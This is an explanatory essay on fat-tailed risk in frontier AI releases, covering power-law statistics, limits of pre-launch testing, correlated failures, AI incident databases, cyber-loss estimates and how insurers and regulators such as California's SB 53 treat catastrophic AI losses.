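# Fat-tail risk in the launch of frontier AI models

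## What a fat tail is, and how typical AI failures differ from extreme ones

A risk is fat-tailed when a few extreme events account for much of its total harm. Wars, earthquakes and pandemics are the textbook examples. Most years bring small ones or none, but a single extreme one can do more harm than decades of the others. Car accidents, by contrast, do a similar amount of harm each year, and no single crash could double the yearly total.

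The distinction matters for AI because of how companies release new models. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic trains a model, tests it for a while, fixes much of what goes wrong and then opens it to a very large number of people, sometimes all at once. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models, and some of their abilities are new at each launch. Testing is good at finding frequent failures, which is roughly what is needed if those failures cause most of the harm. But if most of the harm comes from a few extreme failures, a model can pass its tests and behave well for months while most of its risk remains.

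### Thin and fat tails

The tail of a distribution is the part that covers its largest values. If X is the size of a loss, P(X > x) is the chance that the loss exceeds x. This chance falls toward zero as x grows, and how fast it falls determines whether the tail is thin or fat. With a thin tail, it falls so fast that very large losses hardly affect the total. In the exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, each increase in x by a fixed amount, say $10,000, multiplies the chance by the same fraction, so after a few dozen increases the chance is almost zero. With a fat tail, the chance falls so slowly that a few extreme losses make up much of the total.

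In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Nassim Nicholas Taleb (2020) explains the difference between thin and fat tails with two pairs of strangers. If two random people have a combined height of 4.1 metres, the most likely explanation is that each is about 2.05 metres tall, not that one is 4 metres and the other 10 centimetres. If two random people have a combined wealth of $36 million, the most likely split is that one has nearly all of it and the other has about $1,000. Similarly, a terrible year of losses with a thin tail consists of many bad events that happened to coincide, whereas with a fat tail it usually consists of one event. An insurer can absorb the first kind of year because bad luck averages out across many policies, but it cannot spread the second kind. Taleb concludes that nobody should insure a catastrophic risk without capping the payout.

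The standard model of a fat tail is the power law:

P(X > x) = (m/x)^alpha, for every x above m

Here m is the smallest loss, and the tail exponent, alpha, sets how fast the chance falls as losses grow. A lower alpha means a fatter tail. Doubling the loss cuts the chance by the same factor, however large the loss already is. In one of Taleb's tables, with an exponent of 2, 1 person in 250 is richer than $2 million, 1 in 1,000 is richer than $4 million and 1 in 4,000 is richer than $8 million. Each doubling of wealth quarters the chance, and under a pure power law this would still hold at $8 billion.

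The mean of a power law is alpha·m/(alpha − 1) if alpha is above 1, and infinite otherwise. If we sort the losses into bands, from m to 10m, from 10m to 100m and so on, each band adds 10^(1 − alpha) times as much to the mean as the band before it. With alpha = 2 that factor is a tenth, so the first few bands make up nearly all of the mean. With alpha = 1.1 it is 79 percent, so bands far beyond anything on record still matter. With alpha = 1 every band adds the same amount, so the sum grows without limit. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) notes that the variance, the usual measure of spread, is finite only if alpha exceeds 2.

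Take losses with a minimum of $1,000 and alpha = 1.1. (The numbers are for illustration and come from no data on AI.) The mean is 1.1 × $1,000 / 0.1 = $11,000. The median, the size that half of all losses stay under, is only about $1,900, and about 93 percent of losses lie below the mean. Someone who watched a few dozen of these would probably think of them as a nuisance costing a couple of thousand dollars each. An exponential distribution with the same mean of $11,000 looks worse at first and then incomparably better:

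| Chance that a loss exceeds | Power law, alpha = 1.1 | Exponential, same mean |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1 in 13 | 1 in 2.5 |
| $100,000 | 1 in 160 | 1 in 8,900 |
| $1 million | 1 in 2,000 | about 3 in 10^40 |

In the power-law column, the 1 loss in 2,000 that exceeds $1 million accounts for about half of the expected total. If a company could cap every loss at $1 million, the mean would drop from $11,000 to about $5,990. This would reduce the expected total nearly as much as preventing half of all losses, which would be equivalent to lowering the mean to $5,500. That comparison assumes the company prevents large and small losses in equal proportion. If it prevented only the smaller half, every loss under $1,900, it would remove only about 6 percent of the expected total.

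### Why the average of past losses misleads

All of this assumes that alpha is known. In practice, people have a record of past losses, and they naturally take the average. Under a fat tail, that average is usually too low. If we draw records of 100 losses each from the example above, about 95% of the records will contain no loss over $1 million. Those records average around $5,500, which is only half the true mean, because losses over $1 million account for the other half.

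With fat-tailed data, an average becomes more stable as observations are added, but slowly. Taleb's benchmark is the stability of an average of 30 observations from a bell curve. Matching it takes about 10^11 observations from a power law as fat-tailed as the one behind the "80/20 rule" (a fifth of Italians own four fifths of the land). The number depends heavily on the exponent. Among the one-sided distributions in Taleb's table, an exponent of 1.5 takes 737 observations, while an exponent of 1.25 takes almost 1.9 million, which is more than the number of comparable disasters available to average in AI or any other field.

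A long record without extreme losses does not rule out a fat tail, since fat-tailed risks produce such records most of the time. One enormous loss, however, is enough to rule out a thin tail. Taleb's example is the Argentine stock market, where the crash of August 12, 2019 changed the estimated tail in a single day. Engineers who build a levee to the height of the worst flood on record also rely too heavily on the past, because that flood was higher than every flood before it.

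His remedy is to estimate alpha from the observed losses, which takes much less data, and then to calculate the mean from alpha using the formula. This is better than averaging the losses, but it works only if the power law continues past the largest loss anyone has seen, where there is no data to test that assumption.

One might object that no real loss is infinite. A firm cannot lose more than it is worth, an insurer pays no more than the policy limits, and a war cannot kill more people than are alive. Capped losses have a finite mean, so perhaps an infinite mean appears only when a formula is applied beyond its valid range.

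Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, accept that losses have a ceiling, and so a finite mean, but argue that this helps little. If the ceiling, H, is far above every observed loss, a tail that stops at H is practically indistinguishable over the observed range from one that never stops. The sample average therefore remains just as poor a guide to the mean. They stretch the loss scale with a logarithm so that H moves to infinity, fit a power law to the stretched data and convert back to get what they call the shadow mean. For deaths in wars, the shadow mean is 3.3 to 3.8 times the sample mean, depending on the minimum size of war included. The companion paper, *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), estimates the standard deviation at about three times the sample value. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*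 (2020) applies the same method to pandemics, with the world's population as the ceiling.

The mean of the illustrative losses can depend heavily on H. If alpha is 0.9, the mean would be infinite without a ceiling. A ceiling of $1 billion gives a mean of about $31,000, and a ceiling of $1 trillion gives about $70,000. Only about 1 loss in 250,000 would reach the first ceiling, so nobody could tell the two ceilings apart from a record of a few thousand losses. But the objection is right that a low, deliberately imposed ceiling changes the risk a great deal, as the cap at $1 million did.

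### A rare output is not a fat tail

Whether a risk has a fat tail depends on how severe the harm can be, not on how rarely a bad answer appears. A language model picks each answer partly by chance, so the same query can get different answers, and some bad answer may turn up only once in 100,000 tries. That answer may be nonsense that the user deletes. But a bad answer that appears every day may do nothing 9,999 times and contribute to a death the next time.

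*Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on risk analysis for frontier AI, separates how harmful events originate from how large the losses are once something has breached a critical barrier. An analyst has to specify the distribution of losses before calculating anything. The paper's simplest case is an exponential distribution, which makes the algebra easy but makes a loss 90 times the mean all but impossible. Using it for a risk that might be fat-tailed therefore settles the main question, whether the tail is fat, by assumption.

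Taleb illustrates the practical difference with a thought experiment. An ordinary plane crash kills perhaps 100 to 400 people, and the sensible way to manage such crashes is to make them rarer. If a single crash could kill everyone who had ever flown, people would work on limiting the harm a crash could do instead of counting crashes per year.

How often models fail still matters because people use them at such a large scale. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates expected failures as the number of queries times the probability of failure per query. In its experiment, each model gave 9,000 answers to a set of 90 prompts, and the results depended on what counted as a failure. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.1 percent of the time, which counts as a failure only under the broadest definition. Google's Gemma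 produced essentially no gibberish, but it failed to refuse 14.1 percent of the time. Such a formula gives a garbled sentence the same weight as a usable set of harmful instructions, unless someone separates them first.

If testing turns up no failures in n independent trials, the true failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. Statisticians call this rule of thumb the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np), which falls to 5 percent when np is about 3. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* cites a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", for the rule. Drug safety specialists use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, because the drug may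 still cause them.

If an AI model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At a million queries a day, that would mean 300 failures a day. Lowering this upper bound to one failure a day takes three million tests without a failure, and lowering it to one a year takes over a billion.

A developer who stacks safeguards and tests each one separately can claim a much lower failure rate if the safeguards fail independently. In a system with two safeguards, a dangerous answer might get through only if the model fails to refuse and a classifier, a second model that screens the output, fails to block it. If each has passed 10,000 tests and the two fail independently, the developer can multiply the upper bounds on their failure rates and get about 9 in 100 million. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying AI agents, reports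 a 2020 result for cases where nobody can vouch for independence. The bound is then 3 divided by the combined number of tests, here 3 in 20,000, which is no better than 20,000 tests of the whole system would have given. The first bound is more than a thousand times lower only because it assumes that whatever defeats one safeguard is no more likely than usual to defeat the other.

A developer would also like to know how likely a system is to fail in ways that have not come up in testing. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a version of an old problem in field biology, which is to estimate, from the animals seen so far, how likely the next one is to belong to a new species. In the paper's procedure, the developer draws tasks at random from the expected use, runs the system on each and records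 whether it fails in a new way. Each run updates an upper bound on the chance that the next run will show a new kind of failure. The bound stays valid however often the developer checks it, so the developer can stop testing as soon as it drops below a chosen threshold. On records of real coding agents, the bound was tighter than those from the classical estimator.

This improves on stopping when the schedule runs out, but it limits only how often new failures occur. With the threshold at 1 in 10,000 and a million uses on the first day, the guarantee still allows about 100 encounters with failures nobody had seen. A new way to mangle a file name counts the same as a new way to wipe a hospital's database. The guarantee also applies only to a fixed pattern of use. Li and colleagues extend it to cases where the test tasks come from a different but known distribution, but neither version covers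 an attacker who changes tactics after launch.

### Typical failures and extreme ones

Typical AI failures are frequent and individually mild. A chatbot invents a citation, for example, or writes code that does not run. The legal scholar Noam Kolt, writing in the *Washington University Law Review*, mentions the programming forum Stack Overflow, which banned answers from ChatGPT because so many looked right but were wrong. One user's bad answer is mostly unrelated to another's, and somebody can usually correct the damage by deleting the post or fixing the bug. The developer sees thousands of examples and can train the next version to avoid them.

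Kolt contrasts these with society-wide harms, such as a malfunction in the systems that run critical infrastructure, or the use of drug-discovery software to design chemical weapons. Such harms are rare and severe, and they tend to differ from everyday failures in more than size. Many systems may fail together, somebody is often trying to cause the harm, and frequently no one can undo it. Not every extreme failure has all of these features, and a mild fault can add up to a large harm merely because it reaches everybody at once.

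Each of these features undermines a different part of ordinary safety practice. Common causes make yearly totals unpredictable because the failures are no longer independent. Testing on typical queries gives some information about typical users, but much less about a person who has spent a month looking for the one query that works. Irreversibility removes the chance to learn from the event. Taleb stresses that risks of ruin accumulate over repeated exposures, even when each one looks acceptable by itself. For example, a 1 percent chance of irreversible disaster per launch comes to about 40 percent over 50 launches.

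*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that an excellent average score can hide rare, severe failures, so safety research should try to bound the worst case. It cites nuclear regulators, who require several layers of defence and an explicit account of what remains uncertain. The paper acknowledges that the comparison is limited because high-reliability engineering mostly does not face an opponent. Worn reactor parts, for example, do not exploit gaps in inspections.

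### What could fatten the tail for AI

None of the above shows that AI losses follow a power law, and the record of actual losses is too short to tell whether they do. However, several mechanisms would make a power law more likely.

The simplest is that very many people use copies of the same model. Imagine 1,000 firms, each with a 1 percent chance per year of a $1 million loss from an AI failure. If the failures are independent, about 10 firms a year suffer one, and a year with 30 or more occurs less than once in a million years. If all the firms run the same model and every failure comes from a flaw in it, then in 99 years out of 100 nothing happens, and in the remaining year all 1,000 firms lose $1 million each. The expected loss is $10 million a year in both cases. The second distribution is not a power law, because losses cannot exceed $1 billion, but it puts all the harm into one event.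 *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, states that three providers account for over 80 percent of deployments and warns of correlated losses for that reason.

Shared flaws also weaken fault tolerance, one of the standard answers to rare failures. *Safety Cases* (2024) concedes that developers cannot show that every AI system in a large population will always behave safely. A jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, might work on one system, or a system might go wrong on an unusual combination of inputs. The paper therefore proposes building in redundancy, as engineers do with a cable that must hold its load even if a part fails, so that many systems would have to misbehave at once to cause a catastrophe. This argument is strong when faults are independent. It is a good deal weaker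 for a thousand copies of one model, or for a model monitored by a sibling trained on the same data, because a shared flaw can make them fail together, as with stacked safeguards.

Attackers also fatten the tail. The rule of three assumes that future queries resemble the test queries, and an attacker's queries may not. Suppose a model gives dangerous help on one query in ten million. Ordinary users would very rarely send that query, but an attacker who finds it can send it repeatedly and post it online for others. The relevant rate is then how often the model gives dangerous help on that one query, which may be close to 100 percent. The effect on severity is probably worse than the effect on frequency, because accidents happen more or less at random and mostly where little is at stake, while someone who breaks a safeguard on purpose can choose a target where much is at stake.

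Failures can also spread. Taleb compares drowning in a swimming pool with catching a contagious disease. An infection makes other people's infections more likely, which is not true of drowning, so contagion can give the total number of cases a fat tail even when each person's own risk has a thin one. Kolt argues that the extreme harms from AI would come more from interacting systems than from any single artefact, and he mentions automated trading algorithms that have already caused turmoil in markets. In a textbook model of chain reactions, each failure sets off r further failures on average. The expected size of the whole cascade is 1/(1 − r), which is 2 failures if r is 0.5, 10 if r is 0.9 and 100 if r is 0.99. At r = 1 the sizes follow a power law with an exponent of one half, a tail fat enough for an infinite mean. Whether networks of AI agents come close to r = 1 is an open question,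 and testing one agent by itself would not answer it.

The last mechanism is crossing a threshold. Progress in AI has had sudden jumps, which Kolt likens to water freezing or boiling. In one case, longer training took a model from complete failure on logic and mathematics questions to near-perfect accuracy. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, tries to connect such jumps with fat tails mathematically. The model has a single control parameter, *a*. Perrier leaves open what it represents, but it could be computing power, how independently the system acts or the intensity of attacks on it. As long as *a* stays below a critical value *c*, the system rests in a safe state and the loss is zero. Above *c*, the safe state disappears, the system jumps to a distant one, and the loss increases with the distance. Because *a* fluctuates at random, it has some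 chance of crossing *c*. Under Perrier's theorem, the chance of a loss above *y* equals the chance that *a* exceeds *c* plus an offset that depends on *y*. If the theorem holds, a developer could limit the risk of catastrophe by keeping *a* well below *c*.

A jump alone does not produce a fat tail, though. If every crossing cost $1 billion, losses would jump to that amount and go no higher. The model needs a further assumption, and Perrier uses two. The first is that the jump grows without limit as a approaches c from above. The second is that a itself has a fat tail and the loss grows with a. The formulas for the two are incompatible, because large losses occur just past c under the first and far past it under the second. The worked example, a standard form known as the fold, fits the second assumption. Beyond the threshold, the state grows only as the square root of the distance past c,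 so the losses follow a power law only if a already does. The paper has no data, so it is best read as a list of conditions under which thresholds would produce fat tails. Even without the formulas, good behaviour below a threshold is very weak evidence about what happens above it.

Shared models and attackers are the least speculative of these mechanisms, because both already exist and don't depend on a contested theory of how AI systems change as they improve.

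### What a launch practice can change

A developer deciding how to release a model can act on four quantities. Frequency is how often a failure happens per use. Severity is how much harm one failure does. Exposure is how many people or systems the failure can reach, and duration is how long it runs before someone stops it. Expected harm is the product of the four. Suppose a full launch would produce 300 failures a day, which is still possible after 10,000 clean tests. A company that starts with 1 percent of its users cuts the number to 3 a day. If it notices the problem after four days and goes back to the old model, the total is 12 failures, compared with 9,000 for a full launch left running for a month.

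Making failures less frequent and limiting their exposure and duration are interchangeable ways to reduce harm from typical failures, but not from extreme ones. Retraining a model against common failures lowers their frequency, but may leave rare, severe failures just as likely. Limits on exposure and duration cap how large a correlated failure can grow, even if the company doesn't know in advance what the failure will be. Taleb states the general principle that people have little control over random events and little knowledge of their probabilities, but often have a good deal of control over how much those events affect them. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital put faulty software into use. The fault ran for about 45 minutes and led to the end of Knight as an independent company. A limit on how much the new software could trade in its first hour would have reduced the damage,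 whatever the bug was.

Such limits do much less against a harm that one user can cause in an afternoon. If a model can give real help with a biological weapon, releasing it to 1 percent of users still gives a great many strangers access, and withdrawing it later does not erase what they learned. For this kind of failure, who the users are matters more than how many there are. Besides choosing who gets access, the developer has to keep the dangerous ability out of the model or block its use every time.

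## The record of AI losses, and how insurers judge what is missing from it

No list of AI losses in dollars is long enough to show whether their tail is fat. The public record consists of press reports graded by severity. Insurers still have to decide whether to cover AI, so they rely on data from related risks such as hacking, general tests of whether a risk is insurable, and scenarios of disasters that have not happened.

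### What the incident databases contain

The AI Incident Database collects news stories about harm involving AI and merges stories about the same event into one entry. Anyone can submit a story, and editors review it. According to *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), reported incidents rose 50 percent year over year from 2022 to 2024, and the first ten months of 2025 passed the 2024 total. Daniel Atherton, one of the editors, attributes part of the rise to closer press attention. The database now contains about 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) pools the database with two similar collections and counts 1,901.

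The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds the severity grades. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), by the tracker's designer, describes the method. A language model summarises the reports on an incident and lists the harms. A second query rates each harm using only that list, because commentary in the original articles had led to errors. The tracker grades each of ten kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and invasion of privacy, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Until June 2025 the scale ran from 0 to 10.

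These grades are rough. Under the old scale, spot checks suggested that about a fifth of incidents were rated one or two points away from a human's rating. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently graded ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models matched the experts' eventual consensus at least as well as the experts had matched each other. This is reassuring about the models, but the experts agreed too little for it to show that the grades are reliable. According to the update, language models also tend to bunch their ratings in a narrow band, which loses information about the tail.

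*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses a June 2026 export of the tracker, which holds 1,498 incidents. Malicious actors account for 567 of them, and failures or limitations of AI systems for 314. Only about 2 percent of incidents in the tracker happened before deployment, as the 2026 breach of the model-sharing site Hugging Face did.

The tracker's interactive chart shows counts by severity, which change as the project adds and regrades incidents. Pairs of human annotators graded an older set of 99 incidents, which is small enough to work through by hand. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* lists 46 of these as negligible, 19 as minor, 12 as moderate and 6 as severe, with 16 unclear.

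### Why the grades do not yield a tail exponent

Severe incidents are the rarest in that set, as they would be with either a thin or a fat tail. Telling the two apart requires knowing how much worse each grade is than the one below, which a ranking does not show. Of the 83 incidents with a clear grade, 37 were at least minor, 18 at least moderate and 6 severe, so each step up keeps about 42 percent of the incidents on average. If each grade means ten times the harm of the last, the tail exponent is about 0.4, and the six severe incidents did about 80 percent of all the harm. If each grade means only twice the harm, the exponent is about 1.3, and the severe incidents did about a quarter. The mean harm is finite when each grade means less than about 2.4 times the harm of the last and infinite above that, and the definitions give no basis for choosing 2 over 3.

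MIT's scale has measurable criteria for each kind of harm, which helps somewhat. But Mylius does not claim that a 4 for privacy equals a 4 for physical injury, so the grades cannot be combined into a single distribution of losses. The top grade, 5, is also open-ended, so two incidents could both receive it even if one killed a hundred times as many people as the other.

Press coverage distorts the record in both directions. Journalists skip most small harms, so the share of serious incidents is probably too high and the tail looks fatter than it is. Large losses that companies settle quietly go unreported, which has the opposite effect. The sensible counting rules that any such database needs also distort the record, though more subtly. *Whose Risks Count?* includes only harm that occurred, so it omits a near miss that could have killed thousands. It also records the same harm by different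 actors separately, and keeps records separate when in doubt. If one flawed model caused losses at fifty companies, the record might therefore show fifty modest incidents where an insurer would see one enormous one.

The history is short, and it covers a changing technology. Before 2023, the most common sources of incidents included self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation. Since then, Booth reports, incidents with deepfake video have outnumbered all three combined, and reports of malicious use have grown eightfold since 2022. A fit to the whole record would average over systems that have little in common with current models. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) takes a less ambitious approach. It uses a language model to extract the amount of harm from each incident, compares two periods, and treats the result as a lower bound.

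Giudici and colleagues avoid the problem of distances between grades by measuring concentration. They extend the Gini index, best known as a measure of income inequality, to several ratings at once, and find the highest concentration for environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms. This may help a regulator decide which categories to examine more closely. But the index is of little use for measuring the tail, because a few top grades among many low ones give the same index whether the worst event cost a million dollars or a billion.

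The closest thing to a fitted tail describes how wrong AI answers were, without measuring the damage they did. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, put 10,000 factual questions to 21 open-weight models and scored each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (confident fabrication). A pure power law was not the best fit for any model. For 13 models, the best fit was a stretched exponential, which falls more slowly than an ordinary exponential but faster than a power law. Wang concedes that a scale ending at 4 cannot support claims about an unlimited tail. The scores may also be distributed differently from the damage. With earthquakes, each point of magnitude multiplies the energy released by about 32, so magnitudes that fall off exponentially correspond to energies that follow a power law. Nobody knows the equivalent multiplier for Wang's scale, so the fitted curves do not show how heavy the tail of damage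 is.

Two of Wang's results are still useful for launches. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B had the same error rate, 58.6 percent, but DeepSeek's errors became rarer much more slowly as severity increased, a difference that counting errors would not have shown. Wang also tried to predict severe errors on hard questions from the errors on easy ones. The predictions ranked the models somewhat better than chance, but they were too low for 17 of the 21 models and too high for none. Errors at every level of severity were more common on hard questions, and the results on easy questions did not show by how much.

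### What cyber losses suggest

Hacking and software failures are the closest risk to AI for which losses are recorded in money. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites two studies that put the tail exponent for cyber losses between 0.6 and 0.7, which implies an infinite mean unless something caps the losses. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) also finds exponents below 1 across business sectors, for losses from 2008 to 2020, and suggests that this could make cyber risk uninsurable. But *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) finds an exponent well above 1, so that the mean is finite even though the variance is not, and concludes that insurers can cover cyber risk much as they cover natural catastrophes. Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what the studies count as a loss and how large a loss must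 be to count as part of the tail.

In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) give the most recent estimate of how often a cyber catastrophe far larger than any on record should occur. They had only 24 catastrophes in 30 years to work with, too few to fit a distribution. So they used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for smaller events with the same structure, in which one cause harmed several victims. They found more than 150 and ranked them by number of victims, on the theory that small and large events follow the same law. A power law fitted well.

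They report an exponent of 1.74, but for the probability density. For the chance that a loss exceeds x, the convention used so far, it is 0.74. A tenfold larger event is then about 5.5 times rarer. Taking the largest event of the period, the 2023 theft of data through the file-transfer software MOVEit, as a $2 billion loss, their return periods are as follows:

| Loss | Average time between such events | Loss divided by that time |
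|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 4.2 years | $0.5 billion a year |
| $20 billion | 28 years | $0.7 billion a year |
| $200 billion | 206 years | $1.0 billion a year |
| $2 trillion | 906 years | $2.2 billion a year |

Henderson and colleagues find this encouraging because five natural disasters in the last 20 years cost over $100 billion each, and a $200 billion cyber loss every two centuries would be bearable by comparison. The last column is less encouraging because it rises with size, as it must when the exponent is below 1. Most of the expected loss therefore lies in events larger than any in the data. The return periods are also very uncertain. The standard deviation for the $200 billion event is 621 years, three times the estimate. A lognormal distribution, which has a finite mean, fits the claims about as well as the power law.

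The conclusion also depends on using the number of victims as a stand-in for dollar losses. Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that the loss per stolen record falls as breaches grow. If doubling the number of victims raised the loss by only about 60 percent, the exponent for dollar losses would be about 1.06, and the mean would be finite. Whether cyber risk has a finite mean can therefore depend on a modest change in how losses are assumed to scale with victims, which nobody has checked.

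Past cyber catastrophes give optimists some support. According to figures in The Loop, a political science blog, they cost an average of $14.8 billion each, but about 93 percent of the losses over 25 years came before 2008. The 2017 NotPetya attack was below average, at $11.9 billion in 2023 dollars. Losses may have fallen because defences improved or because the world was lucky for fifteen years.

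The comparison with AI is strongest where the mechanism is the same. Cyber and AI risks both involve software that thousands of firms share and attackers who look for its weak points, and some AI losses are cyber losses. People can also stop both kinds of event while they are happening. During NotPetya, companies that had not been hit switched off their computers, and the provider of a hosted AI model can withdraw it from everyone at once. The comparison is much weaker for a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, because the harm is then the loss of human lives and nobody can switch off a pathogen. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) proposes borrowing loss distributions from similar risks and letting experts adjust the weight of the tail. This is reasonable with so little data, but the experts' judgment then determines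 how fat the tail is.

### When a risk can be covered

An insurer needs some assurance that it will survive the claims, even if it does not know the exact exponent. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) condenses a classic list from 1982 into six tests of insurability. The loss should be random from the policyholder's point of view. The insurer should be able to estimate its probability and size. Different policyholders' losses should be independent, and the largest possible loss should be bounded. The premium has to be low enough for the customer and high enough for the insurer. The policyholder should not cause the loss on purpose or grow careless because someone else will pay.

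The risk that a chatbot quotes a customer the wrong price meets most of these tests. Independence is the first problem. Suppose an insurer covers the 1,000 firms from the earlier example, each with a 1 percent chance a year of losing $1 million. If their losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year, give or take about 31 percent. With 10,000 such firms, the uncertainty falls to 10 percent. Insurance works because pooling independent risks reduces uncertainty in this way, which also makes large insurers safer than small ones.

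If a flaw in one shared model causes all the losses, the standard deviation of the total payout is about ten times the expected payout, whether the insurer has 1,000 customers or a million. Even if the correlation between any two firms' losses is only 0.01, the standard deviation never falls below roughly the expected payout, however many policies the insurer sells.

Insurers usually handle correlated losses through reinsurance, passing part of their risk to larger companies that spread it around the world. A hurricane in Florida does not damage houses in California, so a reinsurer can cover both. The failure of a widely used AI model would not be confined to one region, and could produce claims at every insurer the reinsurer covers, under several kinds of policy at once. Policy limits cap what an insurer pays each customer but do little to limit the total. Leung and colleagues consider this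 concentration of risk the only new problem AI poses for insurance. They quote Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb one very large AI loss but could not readily price "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

### Exclusions, and where private cover stops

Most AI risk currently falls under insurance policies that don't mention AI. If an AI agent wires money to a fraudster, the loss might be covered by a company's cyber, crime or professional liability policy, depending on how a court describes it. Insurers call this silent coverage, and they don't price it or know how much of it they have. Trout and colleagues' report on insuring AI agents cites a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous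 agents.

Insurers have begun to respond by excluding AI from their policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has issued two endorsements, CG 40 47 and CG 40 48, that remove generative AI losses from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley has filed its own AI exclusion. Others are selling cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and Armilla launched a liability product with backing from Lloyd's in 2025. Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that the market is sorting AI risks by type. They relied on public materials, which may not reflect what insurers actually pay.

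Trout and colleagues divide AI risks between private and public cover largely by how extreme the losses could be. They think private insurers could offer AI cover with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030 if the industry shares data and builds catastrophe models. For now, they advise insurers to exclude losses that start with a failure at the model provider. They argue that biological and chemical weapons, the collapse of critical infrastructure and loss of control over AI systems are beyond what private insurers could cover, and would require a mutual insurer owned by the AI developers, bonds whose investors lose money if a catastrophe occurs, or a government backstop. They fear a repeat of the aftermath of the September 11, 2001 attacks, when terrorism insurance collapsed and construction projects stalled. In their worst case, a disaster that does $100 billion in direct damage leads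 to several trillion dollars in lost output, partly because insurers withdraw.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, also sets a threshold for it. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control.

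Henderson and colleagues also use $1 billion as the line between ordinary events and catastrophes. If AI losses had the tail they found for cyber events, about 18 percent of the losses over that threshold would exceed $10 billion and about 3 percent would exceed $100 billion. The law puts all of these losses in one category, which is sensible for deciding which risks a company must report on but gives no extra weight to the losses that would dominate the total. The word "foreseeable" also leaves unclear what to do about a catastrophe nobody has thought of.

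### Putting numbers on events that have not happened

*Dark Speculation*, by the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and three colleagues, proposes a way to shrink that last group. The proposal is modelled on an exercise the US government already runs for terrorism insurance. Officials describe an imaginary attack in detail, such as a car bomb with 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta, and specify the time of day and the wind direction. Insurers then estimate what they would have to pay.

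For AI, one group would write such scenarios. In the paper's example, a terrorist uses a molecule-designing system to make a nerve agent and spreads it on the New York subway. A separate group of underwriters would estimate how likely the event is in a given period and how much it would cost, revising their figures as real events occurred. The organisers would combine the estimates, publish them with the scenario, and start again with a new scenario.

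Keeping scenario writers separate from estimators matters because people who have just invented a vivid disaster are poorly placed to judge its odds. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) call for a tight link between scenarios and estimates. This is compatible with the separation, since different people can supply the scenario and the number as long as both concern the same chain of events. They object that AI developers mostly measure what a model can do. A score on a biology test is an input to a risk estimate, but it leaves out who would misuse the model, against whom and with what result.

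A scenario that specifies the street corner and wind direction will almost certainly never happen exactly as written, so underwriters have to price the whole class of events it represents. They must use judgment to decide which events belong to that class. If two scenarios overlap, adding their expected losses counts some harm twice.

*Dark Speculation* divides possible catastrophes into those that have occurred, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has yet imagined. Each round moves some events from the third group to the second. The total can therefore improve on an estimate from history alone, which in effect gives every unprecedented event a probability of zero. But whatever remains in the third group adds nothing to the total, and nobody can tell how much remains, an ambiguity the paper admits its method cannot eliminate. The underwriters also have no AI catastrophes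 to check their guesses against, so practice may make them more consistent without making them more accurate.

The mathematics also requires each kind of catastrophe to have a finite average loss, which rules out an uncapped tail as fat as many of the cyber estimates. This assumption is defensible because real losses have a ceiling. But when the tail exponent is below 1, the average depends mostly on how high that ceiling is, and the scenario writers would set it, perhaps without noticing, when they decided how bad their worst scenario should be.

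### Who bears the tail

Even a perfect estimate of the risk would not make a company act on it, because bankruptcy limits the company's losses. Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it could not pay for the damage it might do. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines how far this applies to frontier AI developers and whether insurance can correct it.

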